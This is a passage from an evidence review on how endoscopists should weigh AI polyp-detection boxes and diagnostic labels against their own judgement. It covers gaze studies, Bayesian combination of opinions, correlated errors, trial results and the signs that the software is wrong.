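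Some evidence suggests that people search less widely when they have the software. In the study by Troya and colleagues, participants' eyes travelled a median of 249 cm without boxes and 233 cm with them. In the videos that contained only false boxes, the distance fell by about a tenth, from 369 to 330 cm. Troya and colleagues attribute this to participants "presumably waiting for a bounding box to appear".

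The participants may have been waiting for boxes to appear, or they may have kept their eyes near the boxes because they had to decide whether each one marked a real polyp. They found a median of 16 out of 17 polyps both with and without the software. The study therefore shows that their gaze narrowed, but not that this made them miss more polyps. They were also watching short clips rather than steering an endoscope. The study found no gain in speed, perhaps because participants had to check every box. Their median time to respond to a polyp was 2.97 seconds without the software and 2.90 seconds with it.

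A narrower gaze matters in patients only to the extent that the width of the search affects detection. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, reports that endoscopists who look more at the edges of the picture tend to find more lesions. The Japanese EYE-SIGHT trial, described in AGA's *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, tested this by changing where endoscopists looked. The researchers randomised 400 patients and divided the screen into a grid of 25 squares. In the guided group, the endoscopist heard a high tone when looking at one of the 16 outer squares and a low warning tone otherwise. In the control group, the tone never changed.

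Endoscopists spent 33.7% of the time looking at the outer squares with guidance and 25.8% without it. ADR was 53.3% with guidance and 39.2% without, and observation time was similar in both groups. The improvement came from endoscopists who had previously looked at the edges less than 26% of the time. Detection of advanced adenomas and sessile serrated lesions did not improve, and the endoscopists knew which group each patient was in, so they may have searched harder with guidance. It is unclear from the account whether any of them used CADe. The trial is still the best available reason to think that endoscopists would miss adenomas if they watched the middle of the screen and waited for a detection box.

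### How much of the search endoscopists hand over

Eye trackers record where endoscopists look, but not how much of the search they mean to leave to the software. Barkun and colleagues asked about this in the 13 Canadian interviews they held after their trial, and they distinguish three kinds of trust in CADe:

- **Performance trust** is the belief that the software can find clinically important polyps.
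- **Process trust** is the belief that it fits into the work without too much disruption.
- **Prospective trust** is the expectation that later versions will be better.

An endoscopist may have one kind of trust in the software without the others. Some who doubted its present performance kept using it because they were optimistic about its future. Barkun and colleagues wonder whether this is real trust or a reluctance to look old-fashioned. Either way, expecting the software to improve doesn't justify acting on a prompt today. Low process trust can cause the opposite mistake, where an endoscopist tired of false alarms switches off software that would have found polyps.

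They also describe three levels of delegation. In primary delegation, the endoscopist treats a box as the first evidence of a polyp and responds at once. In supervisory delegation, she searches for polyps herself and uses the software as a safety net. In minimal delegation, she turns the software off or ignores it. None of the 13 relied solely on CADe to find polyps.

Early-career endoscopists tended towards the first level. They described the software as extra eyes, responded even to tiny polyps near the rectum that might not matter, and reported no difficulty keeping up with the alerts. Mid-career endoscopists mostly searched for polyps themselves and consulted the boxes selectively, for example to look again at an uncertain area or to find a polyp they had lost sight of. They said they had learned to ignore false alarms, though this had taken a long time. Several of the late-career endoscopists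 who had given up on the software tried it again every few months, but still found it disruptive.

Barkun and colleagues call these differences preliminary, and with only 13 people across three career stages, they could easily reflect individual variation rather than career stage. Two participants who worked mainly or wholly in research did not fit the pattern. The eye-tracking results are mixed. In the video experiment by Luo and colleagues, false boxes attracted the gaze of three senior endoscopists more often than that of two novices (52% against 43%), whereas novices in Troya's study spent more time looking at false boxes than experienced participants did.

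Endoscopists who said in interviews that they had "learned to ignore" false boxes may still look at them. In the live recordings, highly experienced endoscopists still moved their eyes towards about two-thirds of the false boxes. Experience may help endoscopists dismiss a box faster without stopping them from looking at it.

Supervisory delegation seems the most sensible of the three, because it keeps the endoscopist searching and still gives her a chance to catch what she overlooked. But the interviews can't show whether mid-career doctors found more adenomas by working this way.

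### Habits for working with the boxes

Researchers have tested very few of the changes an endoscopist might make when CADe is running. The table separates habits that have some direct evidence from those that are based on inference.

| Habit | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Look regularly at the edges of the picture | Tested in EYE-SIGHT with sound guidance, but not as a habit kept up without it or specifically with CADe |
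| Move the eyes slowly over the lining | Associated with finding adenomas, but not tested as an instruction |
| Clean, inflate and look behind folds before trusting a clear screen | Inferred from how CADe works, and in line with expert opinion |
| Finish one's own scan of each stretch, whether or not a box appears | Inferred from the gaze studies |
| Identify an edge, a raised surface or a change in pattern before calling a boxed spot a polyp | Inferred from the extra false calls in the study by Troya and colleagues and the unnecessary removals with system A |
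| Check that detection is active after using a tool | Inferred from the products' labels |

The advice to move the eyes slowly comes from *Eye movement patterns associated with colorectal adenoma detection*, a later analysis of data from a randomised trial. The paper suggests that an endoscopist may not recognise a lesion unless her gaze rests on it for at least a tenth of a second, which a quick jump across the screen does not allow. But slow eye movement may just be a habit of better endoscopists, in which case telling others to slow down might not help.

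Detection boxes often interrupt an endoscopist's own scan, so finishing it takes some care. Suppose she checks each stretch of bowel by looking round the edge of the picture and then at the centre. She has covered the left side when a box appears on the right. If she completes the circuit first, the bowel may move and she may lose sight of a real polyp. If she goes straight to the box and then carries on withdrawing, she may never check the top of the picture. It is safer to stop withdrawing, deal with the box, and then complete the circuit from where she left off before moving on.

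She should do the same after a true alarm. Removing a polyp takes much longer than dismissing a bubble, and the instrument may slip back meanwhile, so she may need to advance it again to find her place. When no box has appeared, she completes the same circuit before leaving the stretch. To test the routine, researchers could randomly assign endoscopists using CADe to follow it or to work as usual, then repeat the colonoscopy straight away and count the adenomas each group missed.

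## Weighing a diagnostic suggestion against one's own judgement

A CADx label gives the endoscopist a second opinion on what kind of polyp she has found. If it contradicts her own, looking longer may not show which is right, because some adenomas and hyperplastic polyps look alike even in a good view. How far the label should change her mind depends on how sure she was, how often the software is right, and which mistake would do more harm.

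### The order of judgement

A sensible routine has four steps:

1. Form a diagnosis and say it aloud, with a rough probability ("adenoma, about 70%").
2. Read the software's output for long enough to see whether it settles.
3. Compare the two opinions and revise the probability.
4. Choose what to do by weighing the harm of each possible error.

An endoscopist who makes her own diagnosis first has something to compare the label with. If she sees the label first, she may anchor on it, and her diagnosis then adds little to the software's. Judging first can be hard because the label may appear along with the detection box. GI Genius can run with detection alone, as it did in the first session of the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, so in principle a nurse could switch the labels on once the endoscopist has given her diagnosis. To counter anchoring, Mori and colleagues suggest giving endoscopists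 enough time to weigh outside advice against their own beliefs, but they admit that endoscopy rewards quick decisions, which may encourage the bias.

Reading the output also takes some care. On average, pairs of participants in the experiment agreed on what the software's output had been in 77% of cases, or 94% excluding "uncertain" readings. *White light computer-aided optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps*, a study of live colonoscopies at a hospital in Como, Italy, reports that because labels could change, each polyp was observed for at least 30 seconds and the most consistent label was recorded.

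The evidence for judging first is mixed. In the Barrett's trial, the software helped non-experts when they saw its output after making their own diagnosis, but hardly at all when it was on the screen from the start. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a study whose abstract Fitton posted on an online health forum, found that with medical AI more broadly, clinicians gained more when they saw the case and the output together than when they judged first. One possible reason is that people defend a diagnosis once they have stated it, which makes them less accurate if the software is usually right. An endoscopist who judges first should therefore treat her diagnosis as provisional.

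### Combining two opinions

Bayes' rule describes how to combine the two opinions. It uses odds instead of probabilities. If the endoscopist is 70% sure that a polyp is an adenoma, the odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33. The rule is:

odds after the label = odds before the label × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio for a label is the share of adenomas that get it divided by the share of non-adenomas that get it. Suppose the software has a sensitivity and a specificity of 85%. It then labels 15% of adenomas and 85% of non-adenomas "non-adenoma", so the likelihood ratio for that label is 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.18. If an endoscopist was 70% sure that a polyp was an adenoma, this label lowers the odds from 2.33 to 0.41, a probability of 29%. If she was 95% sure, the odds fall from 19 to 3.35, and the probability is still 77%.

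| Belief in adenoma before the label | After "non-adenoma" | After "adenoma" |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 39% |
| 30% | 7% | 71% |
| 50% | 15% | 85% |
| 70% | 29% | 93% |
| 95% | 77% | 99% |

Suppose she is willing to leave a polyp only if the risk of an adenoma is below 10%. She then has to remove the polyp in both examples, even though in the first the label has made "non-adenoma" the likelier diagnosis. With this software, a "non-adenoma" label brings the risk below 10% only if she had put it below about 39% beforehand. The label can support leaving a polyp that she already thought was probably harmless, but not one that she took for an adenoma. An "adenoma" label affects her decision far more, because it would raise even a 3% risk to 15%.

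The 10% limit on the risk of an adenoma resembles the American standard of a 90% negative predictive value (NPV), but it is stricter because it applies to each polyp, while NPV is an average over all the polyps called harmless. Leaving a polyp is better if the risk that it is an adenoma, times the harm of leaving an adenoma, is smaller than the chance that it is harmless, times the harm of removing it needlessly. A 10% limit therefore makes sense if leaving an adenoma is nine times as bad as an unnecessary removal. Under resect-and-discard, where a missed adenoma does less harm, a different limit may be reasonable. An endoscopist who is still in doubt can send the polyp to the pathologist.

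Real systems are often less symmetrical than the one in the example. In Como, GI Genius had a sensitivity of 97.0% and a specificity of only 38.1% on the polyps it labelled. "Non-adenoma" was strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 0.08, and would lower a 70% belief in adenoma to about 16%. "Adenoma" was weak evidence, with a ratio of about 1.6, and would raise the same belief to only 79%. The ratio for "non-adenoma" is uncertain because it is based on only about eight missed adenomas.

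The specificity in Como was low partly because the endoscopists excluded tiny rectal polyps that were obviously hyperplastic. This left the software with the harder cases, in which an endoscopist is most likely to want a second opinion. Likelihood ratios from a study with many easy polyps would overstate how informative the software's label is in those harder cases.

Endoscopists won't do this arithmetic during a procedure, but their unit could use its own pilot to make a table like the one above, so that they know beforehand which labels should change a decision.

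### When the same image misleads both

The calculation assumes that, among polyps of the same type, the software is no more likely to be wrong on those the endoscopist gets wrong than on the others. This is doubtful because both rely on the same image. Mucus may hide the surface pattern, or a small pale adenoma may look hyperplastic to both. In such cases, their agreement is less reassuring than the calculation implies.

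Suppose an endoscopist classifies 80% of polyps correctly. The software is wrong on half of the polyps she gets wrong but only about 6% of those she gets right, so its overall accuracy is 85%. She puts a polyp's risk of being an adenoma at 30%, and the software labels it "non-adenoma". If she treats the software's errors as independent of her own, the risk falls to 7%, so she would leave the polyp. Allowing for the errors they share, the risk is 19%, so she should remove it.

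Shared errors make less difference when she and the software disagree. If she had put the risk at 70%, a "non-adenoma" label would reduce it to about 23%, compared with 29% under the simple rule, and she would remove the polyp either way. So when a label matches her own judgement that a polyp is harmless, she should check that the view is clean and sharp before feeling more confident.

Endoscopists and software seem to make the same errors more often than they would by chance. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed the data from the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. At their levels of accuracy, the endoscopists and the software would have disagreed on about a third of the lesions if their errors had been unrelated. Experts actually disagreed with the software on about 20%, and non-experts on about 25%.

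People do not seem to allow for the overlap between an AI's prediction and their own information. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and mistakenly treated them as independent of their own information. On average, the predictions didn't improve the radiologists' performance.

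### What 21 endoscopists did with the labels

The most detailed evidence on how endoscopists combine the software's opinion with their own comes from an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. They recruited 21 endoscopists from Austria, Israel, Japan, Portugal and Spain. Ten were experts, with at least five years of colonoscopy and some experience of optical diagnosis, and 11 had done fewer than 500 colonoscopies. Each watched 504 short videos from real colonoscopies at their own pace, with one lesion per video. In the first session the software only drew a box round the lesion, and in the second it also showed its diagnosis.

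Both times, participants chose between adenoma, hyperplastic polyp, sessile serrated lesion, carcinoma and "uncertain", and rated their confidence on a four-step scale. Nobody told them whether they were right. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. Their four main results are odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome with the label to the odds without it.

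| Measure | Odds of what? | All | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Giving the same diagnosis as the software | 3.05 | 2.88 | 3.20 |
| Accuracy | Being right | 1.39 | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Effectiveness | Being right when the software was right | 3.48 | 3.22 | 3.65 |
| Safety | Being right when the software was wrong | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.63 |

The share of correct diagnoses rose from 76.8% without the label to 80.2% with it. The paper describes this as seven correct diagnoses with the label for every five without, which overstates the gain because it treats odds as if they were counts.

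Wrong labels made endoscopists less accurate, with an odds ratio of 0.54 for a correct diagnosis. If an endoscopist would have correctly diagnosed 60% of the lesions that the software got wrong, that ratio means she would correctly diagnose only about 45% of them after seeing its labels. The researchers had set 0.3 as the lowest acceptable odds ratio, so the result passed their test, but another panel might have set a stricter limit.

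Still, the participants used some judgement in following the labels. Correct labels multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 3.48, while wrong labels divided them by 1.85. If someone gave way at random, wrong labels would probably have the larger effect. For example, if her own diagnosis matched the software's on 85% of lesions when it was right and 55% when it was wrong, and she gave way in a random half of the disagreements, correct labels would multiply her odds of being right by 2.2 and wrong labels would divide them by 2.8.

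The participants' confidence, and the confidence they saw in the software, help to explain this selectivity.

| | Very low | Low | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided diagnosis was right, by own confidence | 64% | 69% | 81% | 85% |
| Software was right, by how confident it seemed | 67% | 72% | 86% | 91% |
| Switched to the software's diagnosis, by own confidence | 70% | 74% | 67% | 60% |
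| Switched to the software's diagnosis, by how confident it seemed | 28% | 44% | 83% | 89% |

The two lower rows cover 1,524 readings in which the endoscopist had disagreed with the software in the first session. Participants switched to the software's diagnosis in 69% of them. Their own confidence made only a modest difference, and even those who had been very confident switched in 60% of disagreements. The software's apparent confidence mattered much more. The software displayed no confidence score, so participants judged its confidence from how long a label lasted and how often "no-prediction" appeared.

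Some of the effect could be reverse causation. Participants rated the software's confidence in the same session in which they gave their own diagnosis, so a person who had decided to overrule a label may have rated the software's confidence as low to justify that decision. But the ratings did track how often the software was right, so such decisions don't fully explain them.

Unaided diagnoses made with very high confidence were right 85% of the time, so an endoscopist who calls herself 95% sure at the first step of the routine should check that figure against her own pathology reports. If she started at 85% in the worked example, a "non-adenoma" label from the software would make adenoma and non-adenoma equally likely.

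#### Why experts accepted more wrong "adenoma" labels

Wrong labels harmed experts more than non-experts. Reverberi and colleagues trace this to one type of error, in which the software labelled a harmless polyp an adenoma and the expert agreed. The labels improved both sensitivity and specificity for non-experts, but only sensitivity for experts. The researchers think experts preferred an unnecessary removal to a missed adenoma.

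This makes sense if missing an adenoma is much worse than removing a harmless polyp. If it is nine times as bad, an endoscopist should remove many polyps that she thinks are probably harmless. But the researchers had asked for a diagnosis, not a decision about treatment, and scored both kinds of error equally. The experts may have answered as they would have acted in the clinic. In that case their low safety score reflects caution more than poor judgement, but we can't confirm this from the experiment because nobody asked them why they had accepted those labels.

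#### Did the pair beat the software?

According to the paper's abstract, endoscopists using the software outperformed both unassisted endoscopists and the software alone. Whether they outperformed the software depends on how one counts unclear output. On average, participants read the software's output as uncertain, or did not notice it, for 71 of the 504 lesions. If these count as errors, the software was right on 72.9% of lesions, well below the assisted endoscopists' 80.2%. If a computer program reads the display instead, the software was right on 79.3%, almost the same as the assisted endoscopists.

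Leaving out unclear output raises the software's accuracy to 84.9%. The assisted endoscopists were right in about 82% of the readings in which they gave a definite answer. That comparison favours the software because it leaves out more of the software's results, possibly those for the harder lesions. The data therefore show that endoscopists did better with the labels than without them, but not whether they did better than the software.

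#### Limits of the experiment

Every participant did the session without labels first, so by the second session they had seen each video once and had practised on hundreds of lesions. No group watched the videos twice without labels for comparison, so practice may account for part of the overall improvement. It can't explain everything, because it should not have made participants worse on the lesions that the software got wrong.

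The 69% is also probably too high as a measure of influence. People who judge the same video twice sometimes change their minds for no particular reason, and if they disagreed with the software the first time, any change between adenoma and non-adenoma brings them into agreement. Participants in the Barrett's trial, who saw the software's output soon after their first diagnosis, changed their diagnosis to match it in only about a third of disagreements.

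The label was on the screen while participants made their second diagnosis, at least two weeks after the first, so the experiment does not test the routine of stating a diagnosis and then looking at the label. Because the experiment used videos, participants couldn't wash the polyp or move closer, and they had no patient to attend to. At least one author worked for Cosmo AI/Linkverse, part of the group that developed GI Genius. The researchers have made their raw data public, which allowed Berger and colleagues to reanalyse it.

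### The software alone or the endoscopist with its help

Researchers in Montreal tested whether an endoscopist's judgement adds anything to the software's label. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence vs Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Human Optical Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps*, Djinbachian, Haumesser and colleagues (2024) randomised 467 patients at one academic hospital to two groups. The software alone diagnosed 158 diminutive polyps in one group, and endoscopists diagnosed 179 in the other after seeing its label.

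The software alone diagnosed 77.2% of polyps correctly, and the assisted endoscopists 72.1%. The five-point difference could easily be due to chance, and most of it may come from the mix of polyps. According to MDedge, sensitivity for adenomas was 84.8% for the software alone and 83.6% for the assisted endoscopists, and specificity was 64.4% and 63.8%, respectively. The reported predictive values imply that about 71% of the polyps in the software's group were adenomas, compared with 61% in the endoscopists' group. Both were better at recognising adenomas than non-adenomas, so the software had the easier set. With the same mix of polyps, these sensitivities and specificities would produce a gap in accuracy of about one point.

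The software's clearer advantage was in follow-up. Its diagnoses led to the same interval before the next colonoscopy as pathology did in 91.5% of cases, compared with 82.1% for the assisted endoscopists. The endoscopists' intervals were too short in 16.2% of cases, compared with 7.1% for the software. Fewer than 2% were too long in either group.

Rex, in *Autonomous CADx Program Outperformed Experienced Endoscopists in Assigning Postpolypectomy Surveillance Intervals*, calls this advantage an artefact. The endoscopists sometimes diagnosed sessile serrated lesions, which shortened the surveillance interval, while the software never gave that diagnosis. Rex points out that neither endoscopists nor software can reliably tell lesions this small from hyperplastic polyps. His explanation is persuasive, but the extra colonoscopies would be a real burden if endoscopists made the same diagnoses in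 practice.

The trial had no group of endoscopists working without software, so it can't show whether the label helped or harmed them. *Artificial Intelligence for Real-Time Prediction of the Histology of Colorectal Polyps* (Rex, Bhavsar-Burke and colleagues, 2024), the American study at six centres, is a better source for that. During routine colonoscopies in 1,252 patients, 49 general endoscopists gave a diagnosis before and after CADx assistance, much as in the routine described above. Their sensitivity stayed at about 91%, but specificity rose from 59.5% to 64.7%.

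The practical gain in the study, which Olympus sponsored, was slight. Of the 743 diminutive polyps in the rectum and sigmoid colon, the share that endoscopists could have left in place rose from 47.9% to 49.5%, a difference of about 12 polyps. According to a commentary from the World Gastroenterology Organisation, general endoscopists rarely miss adenomas but tend to call harmless polyps adenomas, and this system did not do much better.

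In Como, the endoscopists did seem to improve on the software's specificity. Specificity was 58.9% for their confident diagnoses with the software's help and 38.1% for the software alone, while sensitivity was slightly lower (94.8% against 97.0%). The two sets of polyps overlapped but differed, because the software's figures leave out polyps it gave no prediction for and the endoscopists' figures leave out those they were unsure about. The endoscopists could also switch from white to blue light after reading the label, while the software worked in white light only. Their higher specificity may therefore have come from this extra information rather than from skill in judging the label.

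### Keeping the two opinions independent

Berger and colleagues argue against showing people the software's advice. In their "hybrid confirmation tree", one person and the software judge the case separately. If they agree, their shared judgement is the decision. If they disagree, a second person, who hasn't seen the software's output either, breaks the tie.

Berger and colleagues only simulated this way of working, by pairing people's unaided decisions from ten existing datasets, which included skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews as well as colonoscopy. In all ten, the tree was more accurate than people who had seen the AI's advice, by 4.5 percentage points overall. The gain was smaller in the colonoscopy data, at 2.2 points for experts and 1.1 for non-experts, and the interval for non-experts included zero. Among the experts, most of the benefit went to the least accurate third.

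If *h* is the accuracy of each person and *a* that of the software, and if their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is:

*ha* + *h*²(1 − *a*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*a*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the software are both right. The other two terms cover cases in which exactly one of them is right and the second person chooses correctly. With the average accuracies in the colonoscopy data (77% for unaided endoscopists and 79% for the software), the formula gives 87%. The reported gains imply an actual accuracy of only about 82%, because the endoscopists and the software tended to fail on the same lesions.

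The tree did better because people stick to their opinions. Across the ten datasets, people who disagreed with correct advice adopted it in only 34% of cases, while the independent tie-breaker sided with the software in 71%. When the software was wrong, people who saw its advice kept their own correct answer in 80% of disagreements, while the tie-breaker rejected the software's answer in only 47%. The tree still did better overall because the software was right 77% of the time. With less accurate software, the tree could do more harm than showing people the advice.

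The comparison also favours the tree, because the tree involves a second endoscopist for a fifth to a quarter of the lesions and the alternative does not. Part of the gain may come from asking another person. In a real colonoscopy, a second endoscopist would have to come to the room or look at a live feed while the patient waits.

When the endoscopist and the software disagree about a polyp, she can remove it and have a pathologist settle the diagnosis. Oleksiw, Djinbachian and von Renteln (2025), in *A9 Implementation Strategies to Optimize Diagnostic Accuracy of Computer-Assisted Optical Polyp Diagnosis*, tested a similar rule on existing data. Optical diagnosis replaced pathology only when the endoscopist agreed with CADx, which happened for 326 of 439 diminutive polyps. Accuracy on those was 82.8%, compared with 76.7% for 378 polyps that endoscopists had diagnosed without software.

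This comparison makes the rule look better than it is, because it leaves out the quarter of polyps on which the two disagreed, probably the hardest, and compares the rest with a complete set. Unassisted endoscopists might have improved just as much by sending the quarter of polyps they were least sure about to the laboratory. The endoscopists had also seen the label before giving their diagnosis, so their agreement was not independent. If two readers are each right 77% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will be right on about 92% of the polyps they agree on, but here only 83% of the agreed diagnoses were right. A stricter test would have endoscopists record their diagnosis before the label appears.

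### When to defer to the software

The case for deferring is that people are poor at choosing which advice to accept, as the Barrett's data also suggested. The Montreal group extended this argument in an early conference abstract on their trial, *A17 Comparing Endoscopist Diagnosis of Colorectal Polyps Assisted by Artificial Intelligence* (2024), writing that units could potentially adopt both diagnose-and-leave and resect-and-discard without any optical diagnosis by the endoscopist.

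The final results give little support for doing this now. The software's NPV was 63.0%, so more than a third of the polyps it called non-adenomas were adenomas. That figure covers diminutive polyps throughout the bowel, not just those in the rectum and sigmoid colon, but it is far below the 90% standard. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*, a 2026 review, objects that matching a modest comparator does not show that a system is accurate enough.

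An endoscopist can also defer to the software only when it gives a diagnosis. In Como, it gave no prediction for 18.5% of the polyps, and an endoscopist who had stopped making her own diagnoses would have had to rely on pathology for those. An endoscopist may also know things that the software doesn't use, such as where the polyp is or how it looks under blue light. Agarwal and colleagues found that contextual information of this kind improved radiologists' performance, although AI predictions did not.

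In diagnose-and-leave, the consequences of error justify deferring to the label over one's own judgement only when the label is "adenoma". An endoscopist who thinks a polyp is an adenoma should remove it regardless of the label. If she thinks it is harmless and the label matches, she can leave it, provided the view is good and her own confidence was high. If she thinks it is harmless but the label is "adenoma", she should usually remove it.

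How often she should make an exception to this last rule depends on the system. Suppose she estimates a 5% risk that a polyp is an adenoma. An "adenoma" label from software with 85% sensitivity and specificity raises the risk to 23%, so she should remove the polyp. The software in Como also gave that label to most of the harmless polyps, so there it would raise the risk to only about 8%, and she could reasonably leave the polyp in place.

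## Recognising when the system is wrong

Some wrong outputs come with visible warning signs, such as stool on the polyp, a label that keeps changing, or a box placed on a scar. Other errors appear as a steady label on a sharp image of an ordinary polyp, and the endoscopist can catch these only if her own diagnosis differs or a pathologist examines the tissue. Researchers have tested several of the visible signs, and most predict errors only moderately well.

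### Poor images

Dirt, blur and distance cause errors in software much as they do in people. Koh, Ng and colleagues (2024) reviewed recordings of 808 colonoscopies with GI Genius in Singapore for *Real-World Assessment of the Efficacy of Computer-Assisted Diagnosis in Colonoscopy*. Of the system's 820 outputs, 168 (20.5%) were "no prediction". Common reasons were stool covering the polyp, a moving picture, and the endoscopist removing the polyp before the software had enough time. The researchers did not count how often each occurred.

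Stool also causes many false detection boxes. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps*, a randomised study, stool caused 29 of 52 false boxes and folds caused 10. The researchers counted only about one false box for every three colonoscopies, far fewer than in most studies, so they probably left out the brief ones. Hsieh and colleagues also list bubbles, suction marks, drug capsules and the valve between the small and large bowel as causes. According to *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy*, a review, a badly cleaned bowel is often the reason for a high number of false boxes. One proposed remedy is to fill the bowel with warm water instead of air while inserting the colonoscope, which washes away stool and bubbles, but its effect on false boxes is still theoretical.

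A correct box can look false from a distance. A *Correction* (2026) to the still-image study by Lei and colleagues shows a box on a distant patch of lining that was slightly raised and discoloured. The patch proved to be a polyp when seen close up, and pathology confirmed an adenoma. An endoscopist who dismissed that box without moving closer would have missed the adenoma.

The light mode matters because developers train a system on particular kinds of image. GI Genius's CADx works on white-light video, according to *A Review of the Technology, Training, and Assessment Methods*, a 2023 description of the product. An endoscopist using narrow-band imaging should therefore switch back to white light before reading its label.

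### Lesions the software was not built for

A system with two labels must assign every lesion one of them or give no label. Sessile serrated lesions are the clearest example of this limitation. *Diagnostic performance of real-time characterization in artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* tested GI Genius at four Danish centres on 772 polyps that endoscopists had removed. The table covers the 750 polyps that the software detected and that had complete data. In it, "adenoma" includes cancers and serrated lesions with dysplasia.

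| Histology | Labelled "adenoma" | Labelled "non-adenoma" | "No prediction" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma | 475 | 14 | 37 |
| Sessile serrated lesion without dysplasia | 24 | 34 | 25 |
| Other benign tissue | 90 | 30 | 21 |

Of the 78 lesions the system labelled "non-adenoma", 64 (82%) were in fact not adenomas. But 34 of those 64 were sessile serrated lesions, which an endoscopist should normally remove. Together with the 14 adenomas, this means that 48 of the 78 lesions (62%) needed removal. The share would probably be lower among all the polyps endoscopists see, because they may have left obviously harmless ones in place, and the study did not include those.

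Endoscopists sometimes recognise a sessile serrated lesion even when the software calls it non-neoplastic. In *Impact of CADx on optical diagnosis of serrated and advanced colorectal lesions*, Oleksiw, Rex and colleagues (2026) examined 79 of these lesions that endoscopists had assessed using CADx. The software called 56 of them non-neoplastic, and endoscopists correctly identified about two-thirds of these. They identified only about a quarter of the 23 that the software called neoplastic. They may have taken "neoplastic" to mean adenoma and not considered a serrated lesion, or these 23 may have looked more like adenomas. An endoscopist would remove a lesion she took for an adenoma anyway, so the more dangerous cases are among the roughly 19 that the software called non-neoplastic and the endoscopist did not identify.

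Changing how a system categorises serrated lesions does not by itself ensure that it classifies them correctly. *Computer-aided diagnosis for optical diagnosis of diminutive colorectal polyps* describes the POLAR system, whose developers grouped serrated lesions with adenomas as neoplastic. The review *Artificial intelligence in the surgical management for colorectal cancer* reports that POLAR's sensitivity for serrated lesions was still only 17.1%, and cites a study in which CAD EYE misclassified 22 of 23 serrated lesions.

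There is much less evidence on inflamed bowel, partly because researchers leave it out. The Danish study, for instance, excluded patients who had come for follow-up of inflammatory bowel disease. The most detailed count of false detections by cause comes from the stomach. In *Evaluation of Computer‐aided Detection for Identifying Missed Gastric Cancer*, 148 of 254 false detections (58%) were changes due to gastritis, such as redness, and another 13 were scars. The proportions in the colon may be quite different, but Hsieh and colleagues list local inflammation and the sites of earlier polyp removal among the causes of false boxes there. An endoscopist may know from the patient's previous report that she is looking at a scar, which the software cannot determine from the picture.

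### Errors on clear images

The Danish figures also give a rough upper limit for errors without any warning. Of the 667 polyps with a definite label, 128 (19%) had the wrong one. In 114 cases the software called a non-adenoma an adenoma, and in 14 it did the reverse. Some of these polyps may have been dirty or had a label that flickered, so the share of errors with no visible sign is probably below 19%. A few of the 128 may be errors by the pathologist, who can miss a tiny adenoma if the specimen breaks up or the cut passes beside it.

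When the system gives a steady but wrong label on a clean view, looking harder at the screen will not reveal the error. If the endoscopist overrules such steady labels just because she feels uneasy, most of the labels she rejects will be correct. She can protect herself by making her own diagnosis before she sees the label, knowing the system's error rate for that kind of polyp, and relying on pathology when a mistake would matter.

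### "No prediction" and labels that change

A system often returns "no prediction" for lesions that need attention, although this is not a wrong answer. In a Singapore study by Koh and colleagues, all 16 cancers received this output. About one in ten removed lesions with "no prediction" was a cancer, compared with one in fifty of all removed lesions. The developers had trained the system to recognise adenomas, so cancers fell outside its task. The endoscopists still took tissue from all 16 cancers.

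In the Danish study, the system gave "no prediction" for 28% of sessile serrated lesions and only 8% of other polyps. Of the 83 polyps with "no prediction", 62 (75%) were adenomas or serrated lesions. Less experienced endoscopists got "no prediction" slightly more often than experts (14.0% against 10.6%), but the difference could be due to chance. Poor technique therefore does not fully explain the missing labels, and an endoscopist who still has no label after cleaning the polyp should not assume that the polyp is harmless.

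A label that keeps changing is a warning that the software may be wrong. GI Genius bases each label on several frames, weighted differently over time, so a change on the screen reflects more than one odd frame. Matsumura, Fujie and colleagues (2025), in *Computer-aided diagnosis system for predicting deeply invasive colorectal cancer*, measured the value of this cue with a different system, which uses still images to predict whether a cancer has grown deep into the bowel wall. Doctors can remove a shallow cancer through the endoscope, so a mistake about depth can lead to the wrong treatment.

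The researchers ran the software on 2,374 images of 303 lesions and checked whether it gave the same answer for every image of a lesion.

| | Same answer on every image | Answers differed |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 193 | 110 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.3% | 78.2% |
| Deep cancers | 12 | 19 |
| Deep cancers that the software recognised | 7 (58%) | 12 (63%) |

Different answers for images of the same lesion were a useful warning, as unstable output was in the Barrett's study and in the experiment by Reverberi and colleagues. Consistent answers were much less reassuring about cancer, because the software called 5 of 12 deep cancers shallow on every image. Overall accuracy was high for lesions with consistent answers mainly because few of them were deep cancers. This warning sign also depends on how many pictures the endoscopist took, since more pictures of a lesion give the software more chances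 to produce conflicting answers.

### A label that does not fit the surface

Suppose the software labels a polyp "non-adenoma", but under narrow-band imaging the polyp is browner than its surroundings, as adenomas typically are. The mismatch makes a software error more likely, by an amount that can be estimated. In *Appropriate trust in artificial intelligence for the optical diagnosis of colorectal polyps*, van der Zander and colleagues (2024) asked 23 endoscopists to classify 60 polyps as benign or premalignant, first alone and immediately afterwards with a CADx prediction. The endoscopists' accuracy rose from 69.3% to 76.6% with the prediction. They disagreed with the software in 501 readings.

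If everyone judged all 60 polyps and changed their diagnosis only after a disagreement, these figures imply that the software was wrong in about 29% of disagreements and 8% of agreements. Software errors were therefore nearly four times as likely in disagreements, but the software was still right in most of them.

The software can be right even when a lesion's appearance seems to contradict it, as one of Matsumura's cases shows. A 15 mm lesion in the sigmoid colon had a sunken centre covered with mucus. The visible surface was irregular, and the endoscopists diagnosed deeply invasive cancer after staining it. The software classified the lesion as shallow on every image, and the removed tissue showed high-grade dysplasia without deep invasion.

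### Confidence scores

A developer can also make the software display a confidence score. The score is calibrated if it matches the proportion of cases with that score in which the predicted condition is present. The made-up example below uses a scale from 0 (certainly benign) to 100 (certainly premalignant).

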